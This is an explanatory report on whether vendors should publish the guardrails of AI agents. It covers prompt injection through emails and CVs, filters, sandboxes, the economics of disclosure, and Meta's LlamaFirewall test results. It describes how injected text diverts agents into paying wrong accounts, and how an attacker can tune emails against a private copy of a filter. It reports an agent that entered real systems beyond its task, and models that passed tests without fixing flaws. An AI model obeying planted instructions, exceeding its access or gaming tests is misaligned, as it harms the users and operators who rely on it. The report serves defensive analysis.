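# Publishing the Guardrails of Open-Source AI Agents: Transparency and Security

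## What guardrails are and what it means to publish them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks. Agents can now send emails, browse the web, run code and make payments, often with very little human oversight, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The companies and projects that make agents, called vendors here, therefore add guardrails, which are components outside the model that check or limit the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Examples include a filter that screens incoming emails for planted instructions and a rule that holds every payment until a person approves it.

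Some vendors publish their guardrails so that anyone can read, run or change them, and others keep them closed. Many publish some parts of a guardrail and keep the rest closed.

### One request through an agent stack

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI agent to "read my email and pay the invoice". The model produces only text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. It writes a request for the email tool. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and adds the messages to the model's input, next to the bookkeeper's instruction. The model then writes a request for the payment tool, with a payee, an account number and an amount. The model, harness, tools, guardrails and the sandbox in which the agent works make up the agent stack.

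Between the two requests, anyone can email the bookkeeper, and the email can contain invisible text ordering it to pay a different account. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material an agent reads to divert the agent from its user's task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden order to approve the application. A recruiter's model reads the order when it scores the CV, so the applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. According to David C, the attack works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input, without separating instructions from data. He doubts that anyone will ever fix this completely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful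 adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes phishing messages that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

The simplest guardrails against this are fixed patterns and rules, where ordinary code compares a text or an action with a list. The code might drop emails that contain a known attack phrase, or refuse payments to any account outside the firm's supplier list. The same input always gets the same result, and a person who reads the rule can predict it. Such rules do poorly on free text because, as David C warns, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. They do much better on actions, because a payment has only a few fields and no rewording of the email will put the attacker's account on the supplier list.

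A classifier is a model that labels text or actions, for example as allowed or forbidden. In the invoice task, it could score each email for signs of injected instructions, and the harness would withhold any email that scored above a threshold. A classifier can detect wording that nobody thought to list. It also flags some harmless emails and misses some that contain injected instructions. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injected instructions through.

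Model reviewers act after the agent has proposed an action. The harness gives a second model the proposed payment, the bookkeeper's request and a written policy, and the second model approves the payment, refuses it or passes it to a person. It can consider context that a fixed rule would miss, such as whether the bookkeeper meant this invoice or last month's. But it is also a language model, so if its input includes the email, the hidden instruction could mislead it too. Some vendors send risky steps straight to a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found four browser agents that ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

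The sandbox enforces limits on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. If the invoice contains malware and the agent opens it, a sandbox can keep the malware away from the firm's other files and from every address except the mail server and the bank. It does not prevent a payment to the wrong account, because the payment uses a connection that the sandbox allows.

Guardrails in this sense do not include instructions to the agent's own model, which are usually in a "system prompt" that precedes the user's request. "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one," Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, says in *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (Zorz, 2026). He cites a security test in which a configuration error gave Google's Gemini access to the internet, and the agent entered three real systems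 before it stopped. Assaraf's team puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, which might allow a read-only query, hold a write for approval and block a destructive action. He has such controls to promote, but David C, who works for a government agency, similarly advises relying more on fixed limits on the agent's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while a model processes material from an outside party, it should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, this would block the invoice task, because the payment depends on an outside email. The payee would have to be confirmed by the bookkeeper or against the supplier list. To decide how much of this checking is worthwhile, people need to know how often a guardrail gets things wrong.

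### Measuring a guardrail's mistakes

Three measures cover most of what vendors report about filters and classifiers.

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a guardrail blocks. A filter that stops 20 of 1,000 ordinary emails has a false positive rate of 2%.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. If 50 emails carry injected instructions and 5 get past the filter, the rate is 10%.
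- Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so the same filter has a recall of 90%.

These figures can make a filter look better than it is in use. Suppose the firm receives 10,000 emails in a month and ten of them carry injected instructions. The filter catches nine of the ten but also blocks about 200 harmless messages, so roughly 96% of the messages it blocks are harmless. A bookkeeper who loses 200 genuine emails a month will want a looser filter, which will miss more attacks.

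Recall is also a poor measure of how well a guardrail stops an attacker who keeps trying. If each malicious email has a 10% chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* emails gets through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten emails and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are rarely independent, so an attacker who resends the same text will succeed less often than this, and one who learns from each failure will succeed more often. An error rate is therefore of little use until the reader knows which attacks the vendor tried and whether the testers adapted them to the guardrail.

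### What a vendor can publish

Each thing a vendor might release answers a different question about the invoice agent.

| Published item | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text (the written rules a guardrail applies) | Whether the rules cover a case such as a payment to a new account | Whether any component applies the rules |
| Measured error rates | Whether the claimed performance would be good enough for the job | Whether the rates hold for this firm's email |
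| Test data | Whether the tests resemble real use and, with a copy of the guardrail, whether the vendor's figures come out again | Performance against attacks missing from the data |
| Source code | Where in the stack the guardrail acts, and what happens when it crashes or times out | How a classifier behaves, if its weights are closed |
| Model weights (a model's internal parameters) | The classifier's error rates on any data, measured on the outsider's own machine | What the surrounding harness does with the classifier's labels |
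| Running configuration | Which guardrails are on, with what thresholds and what policy | Whether the description matches the machine that is running |

The last row is easy to overlook. A product ships with a default policy, and the firm that installs it may write a local one, so the public policy and the one in force can differ without anybody intending to mislead. Defaults can also be weak. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, a security company's assessment of 100 agents, found that the controls that would contain an agent tend to be off by default, optional, or behind a paywall. A researcher who found such a control in the public code would still not know whether anyone had turned it on. Adversa AI also reports that 83% of the defences vendors claim have no public evidence to support them. The company has a commercial interest in such gaps, though the academic counts below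 show a similar pattern.

A company that is open about one row of the table may not be open about the others. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, uses Purple Llama, Meta's open collection of guardrail tools. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot also had outsiders try to break into Breeze, which is known as penetration testing, but gives neither the method nor the results. An outsider can therefore download the guardrail tools but can't tell how well they work inside Breeze. In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, a rule language and engine for detecting multi-step attacks in records of agents' actions, under an open-source licence. Cisco uses Quarry in Cisco AI Defense, which is still listed as commercial in Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, a directory page for products that monitor and control running agents.

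### Who has an interest in the guardrail

In the invoice example, the firm is the operator, the organisation that installs, configures and runs the agent. The bookkeeper is the user, who only talks to it. The vendor is outside the firm and wants to sell a product that customers trust and do not switch off in irritation. The operator wants the work done and bears much of the loss when money goes to the wrong account, so it has the strongest reason to inspect and adjust a guardrail. Users usually see only the guardrail's refusals and approval requests. Publication helps them mostly indirectly, through operators and researchers who inspect the guardrail.

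The division of responsibility between vendor and operator is often unclear. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform's maker, who cannot foresee every use, and the customer, who cannot inspect the underlying model. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. A customer who does not add these modules may not know what protections the agent still has.

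The most obvious attacker is a stranger who writes a malicious email or web page, but users, operators and vendors can be attackers too. A user may try to talk the agent into something the operator forbids. An operator may want to strip out the guardrails and use the agent against other people. A vendor may ship a guardrail with a hidden function. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps to show what publication changes. Publishing policy text adds to an attacker's knowledge. Publishing code and weights also adds to the attacker's capabilities, by providing a working copy to experiment on. An open licence also lets a malicious operator edit or delete the guardrail, whereas a stranger with an email account cannot change the copy that the firm runs.

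### How much vendors publish now

The AI Agent Index offers the best count of what vendors disclose about deployed agents. Its 2025 edition describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen for their autonomy, reach and general usefulness. Staufer and colleagues found 23 of the 30 fully closed at the product level. The other seven publish their harness or agent framework; they include OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Browser Use. Safety evidence is scarcer than code:

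- For 25 agents, the vendors disclose no internal safety results.
- For 23, there is no public information on third-party testing.
- Only four have a system card (a vendor's report on a system's risks and tests) that covers the agent itself and not just the model inside it.
- Nine have no documented guardrails, and only nine document a sandbox or similar isolation.

Half of the 30 refer to a company-wide safety framework, so general commitments are far more common than results for the agent a customer would install.

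Whether an agent's code is open is also a poor guide to how much its developer discloses about safety. Of the seven agents with an open harness, only Codex has an agent-specific system card. Anthropic's Claude Code is among the 23 agents that the Index classes as closed, yet it was the only agent for which Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight of their safety fields.

The counts have limits. The researchers used public information and correspondence with the companies, and AI Agent Index states that they ran no experiments. A blank therefore means they found no public statement, and the vendor may still have tested its agent thoroughly in private. Companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. An open harness may also contain few guardrails, or may call a closed classifier on the vendor's servers.

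Products that operators add to an agent for protection are open source more often than the agents themselves. On 20 November 2026, Agent Security Index, an online directory unconnected with the AI Agent Index, counted 42 of 102 agent security tools as open source. Those 42 appear to include commercial products with an open-source edition, and the proportion varies widely by type. Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners* lists 12 open-source products among 17 that control or inspect an agent's connections to its tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is the main open standard for those connections.) Of the 24 platforms that monitor agents and enforce policy while the agents run, 3 are open source.

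Filters and classifiers fall in between, with 5 open products out of 17, and two of the five look abandoned. The maintainers of LLM Guard archived it in July 2026, and Vigil's last code change was in January 2024. Anyone can still read the code of both, but attackers keep inventing new wording, and an operator who adopts either filter today has to keep up with them.

The dispute over whether publication is wise is older than AI. It goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. For agents, the dispute comes down to what operators can verify and tune because the code is public, and what attackers gain. The firm in the example would want to confirm that the supplier check runs before every payment, and to set the email filter's threshold using its own mail. David C advises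 operators to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures give early warning. But an attacker with a copy of the guardrail can make many of those tries on their own machine, where the firm's logs won't record them.

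## When publishing a defence helps defenders more than attackers

Cryptographers settled this question for ciphers in the nineteenth century. Their answer fits some guardrails well and others badly, and the reasons for this recur in most of the later debate.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. An army gives its cipher to many officers and will sooner or later lose a copy. Replacing the whole system is slow and expensive, but changing the key takes minutes. The key is also very hard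 to guess, since a modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values and knowing the design of a good cipher does not help anyone narrow them down.

Kerckhoffs asked armies to design their ciphers as if the enemy already had them, but he did not ask them to publish the ciphers. Publishing a cipher also lets outsiders look for mistakes in it. This adds little risk, because the key still protects the messages while they look.

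Some guardrails have something like a key. In the invoice example, the agent may pay only accounts on the firm's supplier list. An attacker who reads the rule, and even the list, still has no account on it. To add one, he would need the password of someone who can edit the list, and the firm can change that password at any time.

The email classifier has nothing comparable. Its weights determine which wordings it labels harmless by mistake, so anyone with the weights can search for those wordings. The firm can't swap the weights as it would a password, because retraining takes data, time and fresh testing, and the new classifier will make mistakes of its own. The firm can easily change the threshold, but there are only about a hundred values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and an email that scores 0.02 will pass at nearly all of them.

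### Anderson's symmetry argument

Ordinary software also has weak points in its design, and many people publish it anyway. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions, publishing helps attackers and defenders equally.

He starts from how slowly testing improves a program. Suppose a program has many flaws, and flaw *i* shows up in a single random test with a small probability rᵢ. If testers remove each flaw when they find it, flaw *i* survives *t* tests with a probability of about e^(−rᵢt). The chance that the next test hits a surviving flaw is roughly the sum over all flaws:

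E(t) = Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

Each term eventually shrinks exponentially. The sum shrinks much more slowly, because rare flaws outlast common ones. Using an argument from statistical mechanics, Anderson shows that in a large program the density of flaws with rate r is about K/r over a wide range. There are then about as many flaws that show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. Putting that density into the sum gives

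E(t) ≈ ∫ r × (K/r) × e^(−rt) dr = K ∫ e^(−rt) dr ≈ K/t

where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes failures ten times rarer.

Now suppose the vendor closes the source code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If only attackers suffer from this, the chance that an attacker's next test succeeds drops to K/(λt), and secrecy has paid off. But if the defenders' testers also worked without the source, their *t* tests were worth only t/λ and they left more flaws behind. The attacker's chance is then

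(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

which is the same as for the open program. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. Take λ = 4, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing. If the program is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If it is closed, the testing was worth only 2,500 hours, so an attacker with the source would need about 2,500. Without it he works four times more slowly, and needs 10,000 again.

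A closed-source vendor's own staff can still read the source. Anderson replies that a large commercial product has dozens of inside testers and perhaps tens of thousands of outside ones, so the outsiders' work soon outweighs theirs even if λ is as high as 100. That is plausible for an operating system, but a specialised email filter with forty customers has far fewer outside testers, and its vendor may well gain from secrecy.

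Anderson never said that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice, and most of the chapter is about what upsets the balance. For either side to gain, at least one of these assumptions has to fail:

- The program has enough flaws for averages to mean anything. A supplier check of fifty lines may have one flaw or none, and a few careful readers can probably find out which. Publication favours defenders there.
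- The flaws are independent. Few outsiders looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs during their first 20 years or so. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A classifier's errors probably cluster in a similar way, since any wording that gets through has many near relatives.
- Everyone searches at random. In practice attackers choose where to look, and source code makes it easier to see which parts are new and therefore likely to have the most bugs.
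- Defenders fix each flaw as soon as anyone finds it, and add no new ones. IBM, according to a 1985 study that Anderson cites, fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Retraining a classifier can remove one error and bring back another.
- Openness speeds up both sides by the same factor. Volunteers generally fix the failures that irritate them, Anderson notes, so they are unlikely to study a dull component as hard as an enemy government might. If only attackers read a published guardrail, only attackers gain.

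Having many rare flaws also favours attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours on average. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the same one. A filter for free text is much closer to this program than a supplier check is, because text can be worded in endless ways. The filter's maintainers could correct errors for years and still miss the one that a given attacker will use. This is true whether the filter is open or closed, so publication doesn't account for all of its weakness.

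### Swire's model of repeated attacks

Anderson's argument is about how long it takes to find a flaw, and it leaves out what happens when an attacker fails, learns something and tries again. That is the main concern of Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton administration.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) begins by contrasting the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the American wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". He sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. In his "open source" case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while in his "military" case the reverse is true. Disclosure helps both in the "information sharing" case and neither much in the "public domain" case. Sandbox code probably belongs with open source. Classifier weights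 look more like information sharing, since operators can use them to measure errors and attackers can use them to find errors.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an earlier draft by Swire, illustrates what makes secrecy work with a homeowner who digs a pit on a path and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in. If he survives, he will step around the pit next time, and he can radio his friends or post its location on the internet. Between visits, the owner can fill in old pits and dig new ones so that each attack is like the first.

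In the 2004 model, how much secrecy helps defenders depends on five factors. It helps most when it makes the first attack likely to fail, when there are few attacks, when attackers learn little from each one and share little of what they learn, and when the defender can change the defence before the next attempt.

| Factor | Email filter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of secrecy on the first attack | Considerable, since the attacker has to guess which wordings will pass | Small, since the sandbox blocks a forbidden address whether or not the attacker expected it |
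| Number of attacks | Very high, because emails cost almost nothing | Lower, because the attacker must first get the agent to run something, though a program can then make many attempts in seconds |
| Learning from each attack | Low if the filter discards mail silently, high if the sender sees a refusal | High inside the sandbox, but the program needs a way out to report back |
| Communication among attackers | High, because one successful wording may work on every firm with the same filter | High for a flaw in shared code, low for one firm's own list of addresses |
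| Altering the defence | Quick for a threshold or a rule, slow for a classifier | Quick for the list of addresses, slower for a flaw that needs a patch |

Secrecy adds little to the sandbox's security, so publishing the sandbox's design does little harm. Secrecy protects the filter at first, but that protection fades at a rate that depends heavily on how quickly attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, a review of Swire's draft, Shostack (2004) considered the speed of learning harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. Defenders who underestimate how quickly attackers learn will assume that attackers need weeks for something they can do in a day. Swire's model also ranks the factors only as high or low, so defenders can't use it to predict when secrecy will stop protecting a filter.

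Surveillance is Swire's main exception. Trespassers discover a pit by falling into it, but they can walk past a hidden camera without noticing it. A firm that publishes its email filter can therefore still gain from hiding its alarms from attackers. For example, it might record each attempt to change a payee without alerting the sender.

Swire concludes that disclosure also helps defenders more when many third parties use a system, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when nobody has the authority to order them to install a better defence. A guardrail that thousands of unrelated firms install meets these conditions. One that a single company runs on its own servers is more like a military base, because everyone who needs to know about a weakness works for that company.

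Disclosing a specific flaw is riskier than publishing a design. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of software flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. This finding does not apply directly to a published supplier check, which comes with no list of flaws. The finding is more worrying for published classifier weights, because a program can search them for errors automatically.

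### Private attempts and live attempts

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much an attacker gains from a private copy. Suppose each email he sends to the firm has a 5% chance of passing the filter. Whenever the filter blocks one, there is a 20% chance that the firm notices and bans him for good. On each attempt, he succeeds with probability 0.05, gets banned with probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and otherwise tries again. The last case changes nothing, so his overall chance of success depends only on the first two:

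0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 21%

On average the contest is over after about four emails.

If the vendor publishes the filter, the attacker can install it and test emails at home, where nobody can ban him. At 5% per attempt he needs 20 tries on average, and after 59 he has a 95% chance of having found an email that passes. A program could make 59 attempts within minutes. He then sends the firm that one email. If the firm runs an identical copy with the same settings, the email will pass there too, and his chance of success rises from 21% to nearly 100%.

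In *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), a thread on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to Swire that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that this fails when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. For guardrails, which argument applies depends largely on publication, because an attacker can run a published guardrail on his own machine. A closed filter on the vendor's servers is the kind of system Swire had in mind, but an attacker can still practise on it by buying an ordinary subscription, though the vendor can watch him do so.

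Local changes to the filter restore some of the ban risk. Suppose the firm has retrained the filter on its own mail and added rules, so that an email that passes the public version has only a 50% chance of passing the firm's. If each of the attacker's privately tested emails has that chance independently, and each blocked email has a 20% chance of getting him banned, his chance of success before a ban is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If the firm's changes cut each email's chance of passing to 20%, he still succeeds 56% of the time. To push him below an even chance, the changes must stop more than five in six of the emails that pass the public version. Changing the threshold slightly will not do that. Banning him at the first blocked email would help more, lowering his chance of success from 83% to 50% when each email has a 50% chance of passing. But the firm would then also ban some genuine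 customers, since the filter blocks harmless mail too.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent. If 5% of attackers have a trick that always works and the rest never succeed, the average email still passes 5% of the time, but an attacker's chance of success before a ban falls from 21% to 5%. If an attacker instead learns enough from his first failure to double his chance to 10% on every later attempt, his overall chance rises to about 32%. The example also assumes that a ban lasts. A stranger can open a new email account, and with three independent identities his chance rises from 21% to about 50%. Bans work better on employees and paying users, who can't so easily return under a new identity.

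Practising in private does little to help an attacker get past the supplier check. If the check's code is correct, the attacker's chance of success is still zero after a thousand attempts.

### When finding flaws outruns fixing them

Anderson assumed that defenders fix flaws as soon as someone finds them. AI has made that assumption much less realistic for open-source software, because models now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them.

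The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in widely used software with its Mythos model. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, cites a count of the company's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. In early November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while 4,866 more had gone to maintainers. Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000 in two months while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

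The ledger undercounts repairs. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, out of 5,087 reported. Only 217 of the 629 have the status "fixed" in the ledger, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), which also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

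Human checking causes much of the delay. Anthropic calls independent review the rate-limiting step, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Some of the work now falls on maintainers, who can ask for unchecked reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Stenberg had analysed 34 of them, Poireault writes, and 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. A volunteer who maintains an open guardrail could receive as many reports with far less help.

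Attackers can use the waiting time to find the same flaws. The ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover it. So far attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited.

AI can write fixes too, but it has been less reliable at this. In the 2026 study *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, 1Password researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches passed, and the models often closed only some routes or satisfied the tests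 without removing the underlying flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the success rate may now be higher.

Companies with paid security teams have kept up better. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. This weakens Anderson's reply that inside testers matter little because outsiders do so much more testing. A vendor can now run thousands of AI testers on source code that attackers don't have. If these testers do most of the testing, the vendor keeps some of the advantage λ that Anderson expected to cancel. That advantage lasts only while the code stays private, and Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source public in March 2026.

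An open guardrail can gain as much from AI testing if someone pays for the tests and someone merges the fixes. Nobody is merging fixes for LLM Guard, an open-source filter that its maintainers archived in July. Its code is still public, so an attacker can still use a model to search it for weaknesses.

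## Meta's LlamaFirewall: published filters that operators can test and adjust

On 29 April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free set of filters that operators can install around their own agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a final layer of defence and reports that Meta uses it in production. The paper criticises other safety systems because they are often proprietary and built into the services that run models, where customers can neither see nor adjust them. Meta's *About LlamaFirewall* argues for openness because other teams can audit the defences and extend them as threats change. Meta probably also released the filters because developers were running its downloadable Llama models on their own servers, where Meta could not filter anything for them.

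Anyone who wants the weights of the main classifier must fill in a form with their full name, date of birth and organisation. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The form is unlikely to stop an attacker, who can give a false name.

### The components and what outsiders can read

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that labels text as benign or malicious. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and can score a passage in under a tenth of a second. It takes at most 512 tokens at a time (a few hundred words), so the operator has to split a long email into pieces. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a text counts as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override the instructions a model already has. The previous version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow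 unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful.

Outsiders can download PromptGuard's weights but not its training data, which combines public datasets with attacks that Meta generated or collected while testing earlier versions. They can therefore test the classifier on any text, but can't check whether it was trained on that text.

AlignmentCheck is meant to catch attacks that PromptGuard misses. It gives a large language model the user's request, a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and a few worked examples, and asks whether the agent has strayed from the request. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing planted malicious text. If PromptGuard misses the text, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has moved from planning a trip to summarising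 the user's chat history, and stop the agent before it sends anything.

AlignmentCheck's code and prompt are open, so an operator can rewrite the question that the model answers. The model usually runs elsewhere, though. The setup instructions in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* require a key for Together, a company that hosts models. The firm in the invoice example could therefore end up sending the contents of its emails to another company. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, adds that AlignmentCheck has little to examine when the agent's model writes out little of its reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the component experimental.

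CodeShield checks the code an agent writes. Its readable rules cover more than 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages, and teams can add their own. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, a quick first scan resolves about 90% of cases, and a slower one handles the rest. If the agent writes an unsafe database query, CodeShield rejects it and the agent revises the code until it passes. Code that passes can still be unsafe, since Mierczuk and colleagues saw models satisfy tests without removing the underlying flaw.

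The simplest component checks text against regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe the form of a text, such as four groups of four digits. In Meta's *Prompt Regex Scanner Tutorial*, the default list blocks a stock injection phrase, credit card numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and US social security numbers. Each block comes with a reason, such as "Regex match: Email address".

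These defaults would work badly for the invoice agent, because nearly every invoice contains an email address or a phone number. The tutorial also shows a configuration that scans only what the user types. Invoices reach the agent through the email tool, so a firm that copied this configuration would leave them unscanned. Anyone can spot both problems by reading the few lines involved before installing anything, and can fix them by deleting two patterns and changing one setting.

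### Meta's own tests

Meta measured the filters' effect on agents using AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated settings such as a bank and an office. Testers plant instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how often it obeys them (attack success) and how often it completes the user's task (utility). *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta ran the tests with ten language models.

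Without LlamaFirewall, 17.6% of attacks succeeded. Vaughan reports that this fell to 7.5% with PromptGuard alone, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with both. Using both also lowered utility from 47.7% to 42.7%, meaning the agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks.

The two components seem to miss some of the same attacks. PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, leaving 43% of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck left 16%. If their mistakes were independent, together they would let through 17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16, or about 1.2%, rather than 1.75%. This check is rough, but it is a reason not to trust estimates made by multiplying the error rates of separate guardrails.

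PromptGuard's model card gives a second AgentDojo result, in which the classifier prevents 81.2% of attacks with a 3% loss in utility, reducing attack success to 3.3%. The best competing classifier, from the company ProtectAI, prevents 22.2%. The 3.3% and the 7.5% come from the same classifier on the same benchmark, presumably at different thresholds, so a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge the filter by a factor of two.

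Other figures are based on data that Meta has not released. Two of the claims below use recall, and one uses precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

| Meta's claim | Test data | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 cuts attack success from 17.6% to 7.5% | AgentDojo (public) | Yes |
| PromptGuard 2 prevents 81.2% of attacks for a 3% loss of utility | AgentDojo (public) | Yes |
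| AlignmentCheck cuts attack success to 2.9% | AgentDojo (public) | Yes, with access to a large model |
| PromptGuard 2 has 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate | Private set of English jailbreaks | No |
| AlignmentCheck detects 83% of attacks at a 2.5% false positive rate | Private | No |
| CodeShield has 96% precision and 79% recall | Code from Meta's CyberSecEval 3 benchmark | Only with Meta's labels for the code |

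A jailbreak is an instruction meant to override a model's safety training. It usually comes from the user, so the 97.5% is weak evidence of how well PromptGuard finds instructions planted in an invoice. Keeping some test data private makes sense because developers can't train on it. But readers then have to take Meta's word for how varied and difficult the tests were.

### What outsiders found

Mozilla.ai, a company that builds open-source AI tools, tested open guardrails in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), using any-guardrail, its library for swapping one guardrail for another. The study did not include PromptGuard 2, but it shows how much guardrail results depend on the test.

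For prompt injection, Mozilla.ai tested ten classifiers on 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables with planted instructions, all from the public benchmark BIPIA, and on 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection. Several classifiers caught every attack but also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and Mozilla.ai judged that it let enough harmless text through.

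The published figures suggest that judgement is too generous. PIGuard caught about 10,800 attacks in emails with 79% precision, so it must also have flagged about 2,900 harmless prompts, a quarter of all the harmless ones. At that rate, a firm whose agent reads 100,000 harmless items a day would get about 25,000 false alarms daily.

Mozilla.ai also looked for guardrails that could check an agent's function calls, the requests a model writes to use a tool. For the invoice agent, the payment request is the last thing a guardrail can inspect before money moves. Mozilla.ai took 13,054 test cases from HammerBench, a collection of conversations in which each call is labelled correct or faulty. Two small language models, GLIDER and FlowJudge, judged whether each call used an existing tool, fitted the user's request and supplied enough information.

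Both did badly. GLIDER had a recall of 32% and a precision of 45%, while FlowJudge's recall was 4%. With three worked examples in its prompt, FlowJudge reached a recall of 52%, but its scores were often inconsistent. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.26 or 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three runs on one correct call, it gave scores of 1, 2 and 1, when the right score was 2. Neither model was designed for this job, as Mozilla.ai points out, so the result shows a gap in the guardrails that were available and doesn't prove that the job is too hard. The test did not include AlignmentCheck, which also examines tool calls.

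A later study, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), explains PIGuard's success. Liu compared 15 classifiers, including both sizes of PromptGuard 2. He replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without a language model, which produced 339 tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. He then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled every changed output as injected. He did much the same with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and also used BIPIA.

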